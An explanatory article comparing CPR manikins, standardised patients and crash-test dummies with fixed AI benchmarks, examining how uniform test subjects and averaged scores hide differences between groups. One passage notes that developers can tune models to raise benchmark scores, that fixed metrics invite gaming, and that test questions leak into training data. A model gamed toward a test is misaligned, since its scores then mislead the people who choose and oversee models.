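# Standardised manikins, real patients and fixed AI benchmarks: what uniform test subjects hide

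## Manikins, standardised patients and AI benchmarks: what each holds constant

A manikin is a physical model of all or part of a body, used for practising or testing medical skills. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, used for measuring and comparing AI models. Students in a resuscitation class all press on the same plastic chest, and models that take a benchmark all answer the same questions. This sameness has drawn similar complaints in both fields. Critics of manikins object that makers build one idealised body, while patients differ in sex, size and skin colour. Critics of benchmarks object that a fixed set of questions and a single overall score can hide differences between groups of people and between circumstances of use.

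### Models of the body

The simplest manikins, called part-task trainers, reproduce only the part of the body that a procedure needs. *Simulation in clinical teaching and learning* (Weller, Nestel and colleagues, 2012) gives as examples arms for practising intravenous lines, head-and-chest models for airway skills and pads of synthetic skin for stitching. Learners use CPR manikins to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the chest compressions and rescue breaths given to someone whose heart has stopped. Some of these manikins now measure the depth and rate of each learner's compressions.

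Full-body simulators range from a bare human shape to a computerised figure with a pulse, breath sounds and changing vital signs. An operator can control these responses by hand, or a program can model the effects of a disease or a drug. An early example, Sim One, came from the University of Southern California in the 1960s. *Improving Patient Safety through Simulation Training in Anesthesiology* describes it as a very expensive prototype whose chest moved with breathing and whose eyes blinked. The word "manikin" covers this whole range, since *Healthcare Simulation Dictionary* (Lioce, Lopreiato and colleagues, 2025) includes both full and partial representations of a patient's body.

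The best-known CPR manikin, Resusci Anne, dates from 1960. Norwegian anaesthesiologists wanted to teach the public mouth-to-mouth ventilation but had no good way to do it. *Bjørn Lind* (2005), a profile with an author at the manikin's maker, Laerdal Medical, recounts how Lind, an anaesthesiologist in Stavanger, first demonstrated the method to colleagues on anaesthetised patients, and once on his own anaesthetised wife. The toy manufacturer Åsmund Lærdal then asked him to help with a life-size training figure, and they finished a prototype in May 1960. The resuscitation researcher Peter Safar suggested putting a metal ring inside the chest so that learners could practise compressions too. For the face, Lærdal used the death mask of a girl who, according to a popular story, had drowned in the Seine. He believed that a life-sized, realistic figure would motivate students, according to Laerdal's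 *The Girl from the River Seine*.

Lind tried the manikin on about 200 Norwegian pupils aged 13 and 14, while a control group only watched an instruction film. Satisfactory ventilation was achieved by 73% of the manikin group and 37% of the film group. The trial supports hands-on practice over watching, but it included only one manikin design, so it can't show which body learners should practise on. The design still spread, and the American Heart Association's *History of CPR* credits Resusci Anne with teaching more than 400 million people.

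### Standardised patients

Manikins are poorly suited to teaching conversation, so medical schools use standardised patients, people trained to present the same case in the same way to every learner or candidate. *Practice makes perfect* (Swannell, 2015) traces the first of them to 1963, when the University of Southern California used them to teach neurology students. Thirty years later the Medical Council of Canada became the first body to use them in licensing examinations.

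*Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*, a position paper from a committee of the German Association for Medical Education, reserves "standardised patient" for examinations and prefers "simulated patient" for teaching. Lioce and colleagues note that many people now use the terms interchangeably.

A standardised patient holds the rule of response constant. An actor playing a woman with chest pain mentions her father's heart attack only if the student asks about family history, so the case stays the same even when the conversations differ. Among the definitions that Lioce and colleagues collect is one in which the portrayal varies only with what the learner does. A programmed full-body simulator works on the same principle, since its blood pressure falls or recovers according to the treatment it receives.

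Standardised patients vary more than manikins do. *Student self-reported communication skills, knowledge and confidence* reports that total standardisation is difficult and depends heavily on the individual actor's skill, and that studies of accuracy have found differences in personal style.

### Benchmarks, items and scores

An item is one question, task or case in a test. In an AI benchmark it may be a multiple-choice question in chemistry, a program to repair or a request that the model ought to refuse. The scoring rule turns each response into a number, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The aggregate score then averages the results over all items:

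score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where n is the number of items and each x is the result on one of them. A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly scores 80%.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional benchmark as a fixed test set made from data that developers hold back from training. Evaluators reuse the set so that results remain comparable. A metric condenses performance into a single score, and public leaderboards rank models by that score. A benchmark is a fixed item set if its items are the same for every model and every run.

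The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in *New Report*, a February 2026 notice, that a benchmark score can measure either how well a model does on these particular items or how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which the items might have come. Evaluators often publish one number without specifying which they mean. The ambiguity matters here because the objection that the items are too few or too narrow applies only when someone uses the score to draw a wider conclusion.

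### Why hold the test subject constant

Safety is the oldest reason for using stand-ins in medicine. Lind's first demonstrations required an unconscious person, and a manikin removed that need. Weller and colleagues add that simulation lets students reach some competence before they meet real patients. Safety plays a smaller part in AI evaluation, though an evaluator checking whether a model gives dangerous medical advice would also rather use a written case than put a patient at risk.

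Constancy also makes practice repeatable. Hospital teaching depends on who happens to be ill that week, but a teacher can schedule a simulated emergency, stop it halfway, discuss a mistake and run it again. Learners can practise a single step until they can do it fluently. AI developers can likewise rerun a fixed set of test items after each change to a model and attribute a difference in score to the change, within the limits of chance variation.

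Standardisation also makes comparisons between performers fairer. If one candidate examines a straightforward patient and another a confusing one, their marks reflect the patients as well as the candidates. For this reason, Ferrell defines the standardised patient in *Clinical performance assessment using standardized patients* by a portrayal that does not vary from student to student. In interviews for *Validating simulated patient programmes in Obstetrics and Gynaecology education*, one standardised patient said that no hospital could supply a case of type 2 diabetes with an infected wound for every student on the same day. AI evaluators likewise give competing models identical questions to make the comparison fair.

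Low cost explains the use of some of these tools, but institutions pay high prices for others to gain safety, repetition or fairness. Lærdal wanted a price low enough to sell manikins by the thousand, and by October 1960 Norwegian savings banks had donated 650 of them to primary schools. Similarly, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, while noting that they cannot meet every aim of evaluation. Standardised patients, by contrast, often cost twice as much as traditional clinical teaching. The surgeon Guy Maddern told Swannell that surgical simulators usually cost $100,000 to $200,000 and sometimes half a million, and that simple box trainers had proved the better choice for basic skills.

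### Learners and models, manikins and items

In this comparison between the two fields, the AI model corresponds to the learner. The manikin corresponds to a benchmark item or to a simulated user, which is a language model that plays a person in a test of another model.

| Role | Medical training and examinations | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | Student, clinician or first-aider | AI model |
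| Test subject | Manikin or standardised patient | Item or simulated user |
| Scoring | Examiner's checklist or the manikin's sensors | Scoring rule |
| Result | Mark, or a pass or fail | Aggregate score |
| People who depend on the performer | Patients | Users, and others whom the model's output affects |

A CPR manikin is more like a single benchmark item than a whole benchmark, because it presents the same body every time, while a benchmark may contain hundreds of different items. The medical test most like a whole benchmark is the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, in which candidates move through a series of short stations, each designed to test a separate skill.

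Manikins and benchmarks also differ in purpose, since manikins are used mainly for teaching and benchmarks mainly for measurement. A poor manikin can therefore do harm by teaching the wrong lessons. Weller and colleagues warn of "negative learning", in which students who train on a manikin that never sweats or changes colour may come to ignore these signs or think them unimportant. They describe this as a potential pitfall and do not measure how often it happens. A poor benchmark misinforms people who use its scores, such as hospital staff choosing between two models, but does not change the models themselves.

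Simulation and benchmarks can both be used for training as well as testing. Medical schools and specialist colleges increasingly use simulation to assess competence. AI developers can choose training data and methods that raise a benchmark score, so that the benchmark shapes the model much as a manikin shapes a student. Yu and colleagues warn that reliance on fixed metrics invites gaming. Developers can also train on the test by accident, when benchmark questions posted online end up in a model's training data. For this reason, NIST began a programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data out of developers' reach, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the questions prevents memorisation, but a secret set can represent users just as poorly as a public one.

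### The argument in five premises

The complaint against manikins and the complaint against benchmarks share a structure:

1. The test subject is fixed. Every performer meets the same body, case or set of items.
2. Real subjects vary. Patients differ in body and history, and users differ in who they are, what they need and how they word a request.
3. Performance depends on that variation. A performer who does well with one subject does worse with another.
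4. The test result does not show this dependence.
5. People are worse served as a result.

The two complaints come from separate literatures. In *CPR training as a gender and rights-based healthcare issue*, Szabo, Forrest and colleagues (2024) draw on resuscitation research and human rights to object that most CPR manikins are flat-chested. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks using tools from safety engineering and measurement theory. The comparison between the two is an analogy, not an established theory, and a finding about manikins cannot settle anything about language models. Each premise needs testing separately for manikins and for benchmarks.

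The first premise is true by design, though more strictly for manikins and fixed benchmarks than for standardised patients, and few people would dispute the second. The argument depends mostly on the third. A difference between subjects matters to the argument only if it changes how well someone performs, and it takes an experiment to establish that. Patients differ in eye colour, for example, but CPR manikins don't need to reproduce this because eye colour has no effect on compressions.

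The fourth premise can hold for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes the test never included the variation. A class that owns only flat-chested manikins produces no data on how its students would treat a patient with breasts, so it has to buy another manikin. In other cases the test included the variation, but averaging removed it. Suppose half of a benchmark's 200 questions are in standard English and half in a regional dialect. One model answers 80 of each correctly, and another answers 95 of the standard questions and 65 of the dialect ones. Both score 80%, but a dialect speaker would be much better off with the first. The evaluators can show this difference by reporting each half separately, without adding questions.

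Even if the first four premises are true, the fifth does not follow. Clinicians go on to treat real patients and may learn from them what the manikin left out, and a company may try a model on its own customers' questions before relying on it. Showing harm requires evidence about outcomes. Szabo and colleagues report that women are less likely than men to receive CPR and less likely to survive a cardiac arrest, and they suspect that training contributes. But they also write that no one yet understands how the sex of manikins affects survival. Yu and colleagues similarly caution that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

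## What "average" means for a body, a default and a score

The word "average" means different things in the two complaints. A population mean comes from measuring a sample of people and averaging the results. A default body is the maker's choice of what to build when no buyer specifies another. A benchmark score is a mean of test results and doesn't describe a person or a body.

The usual CPR manikin is a default. About half of adults are women, so the mean adult chest would have some breast tissue, and the flat chests that Szabo and colleagues object to can't be that mean. They may be close to the mean for men, but in that case someone decided to leave women out. A default can still be a sensible choice. For example, the maker of an arm for practising injections might want veins that are easier to find than most people's, at least for beginners. But better measurements of the population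 will not correct a default unless the maker decides to use them.

A benchmark score also depends on developers' decisions about which items to average. A model that scores 80% on questions marked right or wrong scored either 0% or 100% on each question. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that good overall results can coexist with poor performance for rare users, specialised tasks and less represented languages. Their paper reviews statistical methods, so the warning concerns what averaging can hide, not how often it does so.

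### The average man

The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet introduced the "average man" in the 1830s. He combined measurements of many people into one figure and treated individual differences from it much as astronomers treat errors in observing a star. On this view, the average man is a kind of ideal, and real people are imperfect copies of him.

In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels looked for an average man among 4,063 male flying personnel measured in a 1950 US Air Force body survey. From more than 130 measurements, he chose ten that are useful in designing clothes, and he noted that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result.

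Daniels counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if the man's value was within 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, that band holds about 24% of people. Daniels had to set the limits to the nearest centimetre, which generally widened the bands a little. Nine of his bands held between 24% and 31% of the men, and the band for neck circumference held 42%. For height, the band ran from about 174 to 178 cm.

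He then applied the ten bands in turn, each time keeping only the men who fell within the band. The table compares his results with the numbers expected if the measurements were independent, meaning that a man's result on one gave no clue to his result on another. The expected numbers are based on the share of all 4,063 men in each band.

| Measurement added | Men remaining | Expected if independent |
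|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If every band held 30% of the men and the measurements were independent, the expected number of men who passed all ten would be:

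4,063 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

At that rate the Air Force would have had to measure about 170,000 men to expect to find one.

Body measurements are correlated. A man with an average chest is more likely than other men to have an average waist, so more men pass several bands than would if the measurements were independent. If the correlation were perfect, anyone average on one measurement would be average on all of them, and about 1,200 men would pass. The actual figures lie between these extremes but much closer to independence. Only two of the 4,063 men remained after nine measurements, though that is about 40 times as many as independence predicts.

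The final count of zero was partly luck. About a quarter of all the men had an average crotch length, so it would not have been surprising if one of the last two had passed. Even then, he would not have been average in every measurement. Daniels checked 100 measurements of one of these two men and found 62 within the middle 40% of the population, 29 below it and 9 above.

This result is a weaker objection to a manikin when the task depends on only one or two features of the body. About a quarter of the men were average in height, and 302 were average in both height and chest. Daniels also objected to designing for the mean even when only one measurement matters. If a doorway is as high as the average man, about half of men have to stoop. A doorway for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of them through upright. The right size therefore depends on what the object is for, and designers need to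 know the range of bodies as well as the mean.

### Variation lost before or after the test

Daniels could show how few men were near the average on all ten measurements only because the Air Force had kept each man's measurements, not just the means. But those records included no women, so no analysis of them could show how women's bodies differ.

A standardised manikin removes variation in bodies before the test begins, so even a complete record of every student's compressions can't be used to tell how they would manage with another body.

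A benchmark score removes variation after the test, by averaging. Evaluators can undo this by reporting results separately for each subgroup or context, which is called disaggregation. To do so, they need the result on each item and a label for its subgroup or context. Sometimes they can add the labels later, for example by rereading the questions and marking those in dialect. An outsider who has only the published score can't disaggregate it.

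Breaking scores down by group also has statistical limits, since a score from a handful of items is imprecise. Bi and colleagues caution that small groups are both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance. An evaluator who searches enough groups will find one in which a model seems to do badly, and then needs new items to check whether the weakness is real.

Like the manikin, a benchmark with no items for a subgroup cannot show results for that subgroup. If all its questions are in English, no breakdown of the results can show how a model answers in Welsh, and the developers would have to write or collect Welsh questions to find out. By contrast, a training centre that tests students on three different manikins but reports one pass rate can still recover the variation from its records. The useful thing to establish about any test is therefore whether it included the subgroup in question.

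### Crash-test dummies

Crash-test dummies have the same problem as manikins, although engineers use them to judge a car rather than a student. Sensors in the dummy record forces and movements, which engineers use to estimate a person's risk of injury.

The standard dummy in the US government's five-star ratings dates from 1978 and represents a man of 5 feet 9 inches and 171 pounds, according to The Mining Journal's *New crash test dummy represents women* (2025). Daniels's average airman was also about 5 feet 9. This dummy is closer to a population mean than a CPR manikin is, but it still reflects a choice to use men as the population.

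The ratings come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) explains that early work centred on a midsize man, whose dimensions engineers then scaled to represent a large man and a small woman. The small woman is at the 5th percentile, so about 95% of women are bigger. Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) confirms that federal frontal crash and airbag tests do use such a dummy. But Vogel (2026) objects that NHTSA uses no female dummy of average size, and puts female dummies in the driver's seat in only one test. The tests therefore produce no results for an average woman at the wheel, and reanalysing the ratings cannot supply them.

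Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested dummies of an average woman and an average man in rear impacts at 16 km/h, using seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that tests with one sex are inadequate for predicting how the other will move. Svensson chose these seats because they had protected men's and women's necks to significantly different degrees in real crashes, so the experiment can't show how common such differences are.

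#### Are women at greater risk?

The broadest recent evidence is *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of US crash records from 2000 to 2022 for NHTSA. It used 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types, and adjusted for other features of the occupant, crash and vehicle. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men in none. Chance alone would produce about four such results in each direction. The 39 results overlap, though, because a broken ankle, for example, also counts as a leg injury. The researchers also had to estimate at least one missing value for about 68% of occupants.

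The size of the gap depends on the injury. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 1.46 times men's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In its press release, NHTSA calls this a 46% higher risk, which is roughly correct only when injuries are rare. For deaths, Craig and colleagues found no significant difference in any crash type.

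Other analyses find more deaths among women in comparable crashes, but the difference is smaller in newer vehicles. NHTSA estimates that women's risk of death was 18.3% higher than men's in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, and 6.3% higher in those from 2010 to 2020. For model years 2015 to 2020 alone, its press release puts the difference at 2.9%. The Mining Journal was still quoting 17% in November 2025, which matches the figure from a 2013 NHTSA study mostly of cars without modern seat belts and airbags.

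Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, argue that much of women's greater injury risk comes from differences in vehicles rather than bodies. According to IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), around 70% of the women who crashed were in cars, compared with about 60% of the men. More than 20% of the men were in pickups, but fewer than 5% of the women were. Men also tended to drive heavier vehicles within each class and were more often in the striking vehicle, whose driver is at lower risk.

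Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, tested this explanation by comparing belted drivers in similar frontal crashes. Women still had 2.23 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, especially to the arms and legs. For serious injuries elsewhere in the body, the odds were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.98. The margin of error for that ratio is 0.56 to 1.7, so the odds could still differ considerably in either direction.

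Vehicle choice may not explain the whole difference in deaths. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, estimate that in crashes from 2010 to 2020, a 25-year-old woman in a passenger car was about 12% more likely to die than a man of the same age. They found the same tendency across vehicle types, and with or without seat belts and airbags. The sample is defined by when the crash happened, not when the car was made, so it includes older cars, in which the gap is wider.

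Women could be more easily hurt than men in every car while the same cars remained safest for both sexes, so even an injury gap that comes from the body does not show that male dummies lead engineers to favour the wrong cars. The choice of dummy matters most when the difference in safety between two cars depends on who is sitting in them, which is called an interaction. Brumbelow and Jermakian found that better crash protection helped women as much as men, or more, for most injuries, so tests with a male dummy have carried over to women reasonably well in that respect. For whiplash, however, Svensson's two seats are evidence of an interaction.

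A single dummy also leaves out differences other than sex, such as age. When Craig and colleagues combined all crashes other than rollovers, people aged 65 and over had about five times the odds of serious injury of those aged 13 to 24. Women had 1.15 times the odds of men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Partly for this reason, a new female dummy would solve only part of the problem. In *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, IIHS calls for tools besides physical dummies to cover more shapes and sizes of people.

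#### The THOR-05F

The THOR-05F is the proposed replacement for the small female dummy. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. Its designers used data from women's bodies instead of scaling down data from men's. In early rear-seat tests, its chest broke and sensors failed, so engineers redesigned it. NHTSA then analysed more than 570 tests across several laboratories and found no problem with the consistency of the results.

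NHTSA released the drawings and test manuals for the THOR-05F in November 2025, but in late 2026 the dummy is not yet part of US safety regulations. NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress lists the seating procedures and injury criteria as unfinished. The criteria convert a sensor reading into a risk of injury, so without them regulators can't decide what readings to require of a car. NHTSA also plans further crash tests in a range of vehicles. Humanetics' *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* gives 2027 or 2028 as the target for completing the rules. A Senate bill, the She DRIVES Act, would require tests with female dummies, but according to LegisLetter's *S. 161* (2026) it had not passed by June 2026.

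Adding body types to crash tests is expensive. Fortune (2025) reports that a fully equipped female dummy from Humanetics costs around $1 million, about twice as much as the current type. The THOR-05F, like the dummy it would replace, represents a woman at the 5th percentile. NHTSA is still gathering data to decide whether it needs a physical dummy of an average woman. Meanwhile, its researchers use computer models of an average woman. They can change the shape of the ribcage and pelvis in these models and rerun the crash.

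## What mass-produced manikins leave out

US regulators specify the height and weight of a crash-test dummy. CPR manikins count as medical devices in the United States, but Szabo and colleagues found no mention of sex or body type in the federal rules for such devices. Manufacturers therefore choose the bodies themselves. Several research teams have counted manikins, in catalogues or in the organisations that use them, to find out what the manufacturers chose.

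### Manikins on sale and in use

Szabo and colleagues searched the websites of suppliers listed as exhibitors at nine simulation and resuscitation conferences, first in 2021 and again in November 2022. They found nine manufacturers selling 20 manikins designed for adult CPR. One of the 20 had breasts, and the maker of another offered them as an add-on. One had a large body, while the others had roughly the build of a 70 kg man. The researchers excluded full-body simulators, because CPR is not their main purpose.

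Manufacturers presented five of the 20 manikins as female, including Resusci Anne, but four of those five had flat chests. Skin tone varied more, since buyers could choose between two or more tones for 13 of the manikins. The one manikin with built-in breasts came only in white. Szabo and colleagues write that 90% of the available manikins appear white, lean and androgynous, which is hard to reconcile with the choice of tones in their own results.

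A catalogue shows what organisations could buy, and researchers have to ask the organisations what they own. In the DIVERSE survey (2022), Liblik and colleagues asked institutions, businesses and charities that certify people in CPR in North and Latin America. Veigl, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *CPR manikin diversity for BLS education*, reached organisations in 43 countries through resuscitation networks and national councils. (BLS, or basic life support, means CPR and the use of a defibrillator.)

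Two more surveys cover the full-body simulators that Szabo and colleagues left out. *Skin Tone and Gender of High-Fidelity Simulation Manikins* (Wofford, Brown and colleagues, 2023) randomly sampled 80 of the 220 US programmes that train doctors in emergency medicine, and 59 replied. *The skin color and gender of high-fidelity simulation manikins* (Wofford, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sampled 55 of the 559 US simulation centres, and 41 replied. Both sets of answers date from 2021.

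| Manikins counted | Female or with breasts | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 adult CPR models on the world market | 1 model | 13 models available in two or more tones |
| 2,383 CPR manikins at 56 organisations in the Americas | 6% of manikins | 12% of manikins non-white |
| 5,364 manikins at 133 organisations in 43 countries | 20% of organisations use one | 33% of organisations use a non-white one |
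| 348 simulators in US emergency medicine training | 31% of simulators | 52% light, 38% medium, 10% dark |
| About 500 simulators at 41 US simulation centres | 36% of simulators | 52% light, 31% medium, 18% dark |

The percentages from the 43-country survey are shares of organisations, not of manikins. An organisation with one female manikin among fifty counts towards the 20%, so that figure is compatible with the much lower 6% in the Americas. Veigl and colleagues also found that 55% of organisations used only white, flat-chested, lean manikins. Almost a fifth of respondents put a bra on a standard manikin to represent a woman. Organisations that care about the subject may have been more likely to respond, in which case manikins at other organisations are probably even more uniform.

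Manikins with large bodies were rarer than female ones. In the Americas, fewer than 1% of manikins weren't lean, and 1% represented a pregnant woman.

By 2022, most CPR manikins came in a choice of skin tones, yet only 12% of those owned by organisations in the Americas were non-white. The shortage of darker manikins therefore seems to have more to do with what organisations own than with what manufacturers offer. However, almost no manikins were available with breasts or a large body.

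Classrooms differ from catalogues partly because manikins last for years. When Wofford and colleagues asked simulation centres why they had few simulators of a particular skin colour, 13 of the 41 said theirs were old and the choice had not existed when they bought them. Laerdal, for example, brought out medium and dark versions of its Nursing Anne simulator only in 2018. Eight centres blamed cost. Wofford and colleagues put the price of a full-body simulator at between $10,000 and $100,000. Manufacturers generally charge the same whatever its sex or skin colour, they report, so the expense comes from replacing a simulator that still works.

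Some centres saw no need for change. One replied that it had never needed a female simulator. Another found its female simulators useful for maternity scenarios but preferred male ones for most others, so it used female simulators mainly when the scenario depended on the patient's sex.

In both surveys, Wofford and colleagues conclude that simulators do not reflect the US population. This is clear for sex, since 64% of simulators in one survey and 69% in the other were male. The conclusion about skin tone depends on a rough estimate. The US census records race and ethnicity but not skin tone, so the researchers classed all non-Hispanic white people as light-skinned and divided everyone else equally between medium and dark. This gave about 60% light, 20% medium and 20% dark. By that standard, the programmes and centres had too few light-skinned simulators. Dark-skinned simulators were also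 underrepresented, by half in emergency medicine programmes but only slightly in simulation centres.

Ownership doesn't show which manikins learners encounter. *Factors analysis of lower probability of receiving bystander CPR in females*, a 2025 web survey of individuals, found that only 24 of 206 men and 35 of 227 women had ever encountered a female manikin. More than half of the respondents were medical students, who had more contact with female manikins than the others did. Of the 48 respondents who worked outside medicine, one had encountered a female manikin.

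Online teaching material is just as uniform. *Diversity of CPR manikins for basic life support education* (2025), a review of research on varied manikins, describes a search of 874 CPR videos that found ten with a female manikin. *CPR mannikins used in instructive social media posts lack diversity* reports that a companion to the DIVERSE survey found a similar lack of variety in those posts. Even researchers have had trouble obtaining varied manikins. In seven of the 11 experiments in the review, they modified a standard manikin themselves, and none of the 11 used a commercially available female manikin.

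These counts are getting old, and some organisations have since changed their manikins. Covenant Health's *Diverse mannequins used in basic life support training for the first time* reports that in June 2025 a Canadian health provider began teaching its staff on manikins of several races, sexes and body types. No later count of the whole market shows how common such purchases have become.

### Springs and chests

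The surveys record features that a buyer can see. Chests also vary in stiffness, meaning how much force it takes to push them down. Stiffness directly affects compressions, but a buyer can't see it in a catalogue.

In a CPR manikin, a spring supplies the resistance. The usual kind is linear:

force = stiffness × depth

If a manikin's chest is a linear spring, pushing it down 40 mm takes exactly twice the force of pushing it down 20 mm, and a single number, the stiffness, describes its resistance at every depth. *A randomized cross-over study of the quality of cardiopulmonary resuscitation among females* (Trowbridge, Parekh and colleagues, 2009) contrasts such manikins with patients, whose chests are strongly non-linear. The extra force needed to push a patient's chest down another centimetre depends on how far down it already is. Someone who trains on a spring therefore learns a pattern of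 resistance that patients' chests do not follow.

Patients also differ greatly. Among adults whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the force needed to push the chest down 38 mm ranged from 98 to 530 newtons, equal to the weight of about 10 to 54 kg. Trowbridge and colleagues took these figures from *Compression force-depth relationship during out-of-hospital cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, which Tomlinson, Nysaether and colleagues published in 2007. Guidelines at the time set 38 mm as the minimum depth. The 2010 guidelines raised it to 50 mm, although *What is the role of chest compression depth during out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2012) notes that few data from patients supported the change.

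A single patient's chest also took less force to compress as the number of compressions rose, so a rescuer who kept pushing equally hard would have gone deeper over time. A manikin's spring does not soften in this way during a class.

The manikin that Trowbridge and colleagues used was close to the average patient in stiffness. It needed 34.6 kg of force to reach a depth of 38 mm, compared with 32 kg for the average patient. But the softest chest in the range needed less than a third of the manikin's force, and the stiffest needed more than one and a half times as much. As with Daniels's airmen, many individuals were far from the mean, even though the manikin was close to it.

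Trowbridge and colleagues, one of whom worked for Laerdal, called for manikins that could simulate different chests. Laerdal now supplies interchangeable springs for Resusci Anne that need 30, 50 or 60 kg of force to reach 50 mm. Because the springs are linear, the force each would need at 38 mm is easy to work out and compare with the patients' range:

| Chest | Force to reach 38 mm |
|---|---|
| Softest patient | 98 newtons |
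| Soft spring (30 kg) | 224 newtons |
| Standard spring (50 kg) | 373 newtons |
| Hard spring (60 kg) | 447 newtons |
| Stiffest patient | 530 newtons |

The three springs cover about half of the patients' range of stiffness, leaving out the softest and stiffest chests. This comparison holds only at a depth of 38 mm, because a spring that matches a patient at one depth will generally not match at another.

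Rescuers can compress a stiff chest deeply enough by pushing harder. In a laboratory, trained ambulance crews have reached the guideline depth even on the stiffest chest they were given. Stiffness becomes a problem when rescuers run out of strength or misjudge how deep they have gone, and both depend on the rescuer as well as the chest.

### How a single spring can hide a difference between learners

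Suppose a harder spring made everyone's compressions 5 mm shallower. An instructor who had only the softer spring would overestimate how deep students could compress a stiff chest, but by the same amount for each student. The students' ranking and the gaps between them would not change, and an instructor who knew about the 5 mm could subtract it.

That correction fails if the harder spring reduces depth more for some students than for others. Tests on one spring can't show this, because it requires comparing each student's results on different springs.

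In three experiments described in *Diversity of CPR manikins for basic life support education*, health professionals compressed obese manikins significantly less deeply than standard ones. The body therefore affects performance on average, but the average doesn't show whether the loss was similar for everyone or fell mostly on certain rescuers, so the two cases are easy to confuse.

Thurlow, Rehnberg and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on that second question in *Elbow flexion enables rescuers with low BMI to deliver chest compressions*. They trained 23 university students in CPR, nine men and 14 women aged 20 to 35, all with a normal or low body mass index (BMI, weight in relation to height). Each student performed three five-minute sessions on a Laerdal manikin, one with each of the springs described above, in random order. The students paused for six seconds after every 30 compressions,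 as if giving rescue breaths, and rested between sessions. The guidelines call for compressions 50 to 60 mm deep.

| Spring | Men's average depth | Women's average depth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 59 mm | 58 mm | 1 mm |
| Standard | 56 mm | 49 mm | 7 mm |
| Hard | 52 mm | 42 mm | 10 mm |

The hard spring cost the men 7 mm compared with the soft one, and it cost the women 16 mm. The size of the interaction between these two springs is the difference between those losses:

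(58 − 42) − (59 − 52) = 9 mm

An instructor with only the soft spring would have concluded that the men and women performed equally well, while one with only the hard spring would have seen a gap of 10 mm. Each conclusion would have been accurate only for the spring used.

Men averaged deeper compressions than women on all three springs, so the interaction changes only the size of the gap. It matters mostly for whether each group reaches the minimum of 50 mm. Both groups averaged well above that on the soft spring. The women averaged 1 mm too shallow on the standard spring and 8 mm too shallow on the hard spring, while the men's average still met the minimum on both.

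Averaging can hide the gap even when a class owns all three springs. Over the three sessions, the men averaged about 56 mm and the women just under 50 mm. An instructor who saw only these averages might think the women had narrowly missed the target, when they had passed comfortably on one spring and failed clearly on another.

Part of the pattern may come from the target. Students aiming for 50 to 60 mm had no reason to push the soft spring any further, even if they could. The nearly equal results on that spring therefore show that both men and women were strong enough for that chest, but not whether one group had more strength to spare.

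#### How firm is the result?

Thurlow and colleagues designed the study to compare springs, and they describe their comparison of men with women as exploratory. They calculated that a reliable comparison of the sexes would have needed 21 people in each group. The difference between men and women was not statistically significant on the soft spring but was significant on the other two. This pattern alone does not show that the difference varies with the spring, and the researchers report no direct test of that interaction.

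The published averages and spreads allow a rough check. If the soft and hard sessions are treated as though different people had performed them, the 9 mm interaction is almost three times its standard error, a measure of how much such an estimate typically varies by chance. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the interaction. A proper test would use each student's own loss of depth, and might give a stronger or weaker result. The paper also gives the men's average on the soft spring as both 58 and 59 mm, but the difference is too small to alter the pattern.

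Sex may not be the real cause. The men had a higher average BMI, and people compress a chest partly with their upper-body weight. Thurlow and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices weighing less than 56 kg were more than six times as likely as heavier ones to give inadequate compressions, but they found no relationship between BMI and depth in their own data. The study had too few participants, none of them overweight, to separate the effects of sex, weight and strength.

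The researchers mainly wanted to know whether smaller rescuers make up for their size by bending and straightening their elbows, contrary to the standard advice to keep the arms straight. On the hard spring, the women bent their elbows by 9 degrees on average and the men by 5. Thurlow and colleagues suggest that this helps smaller rescuers reach the recommended depth. But the women bent their elbows most on the spring where they fell furthest short of that depth, and the amount of bending did not by itself predict depth. The title's claim that elbow flexion "enables" these rescuers to meet the guidelines goes further than these results.

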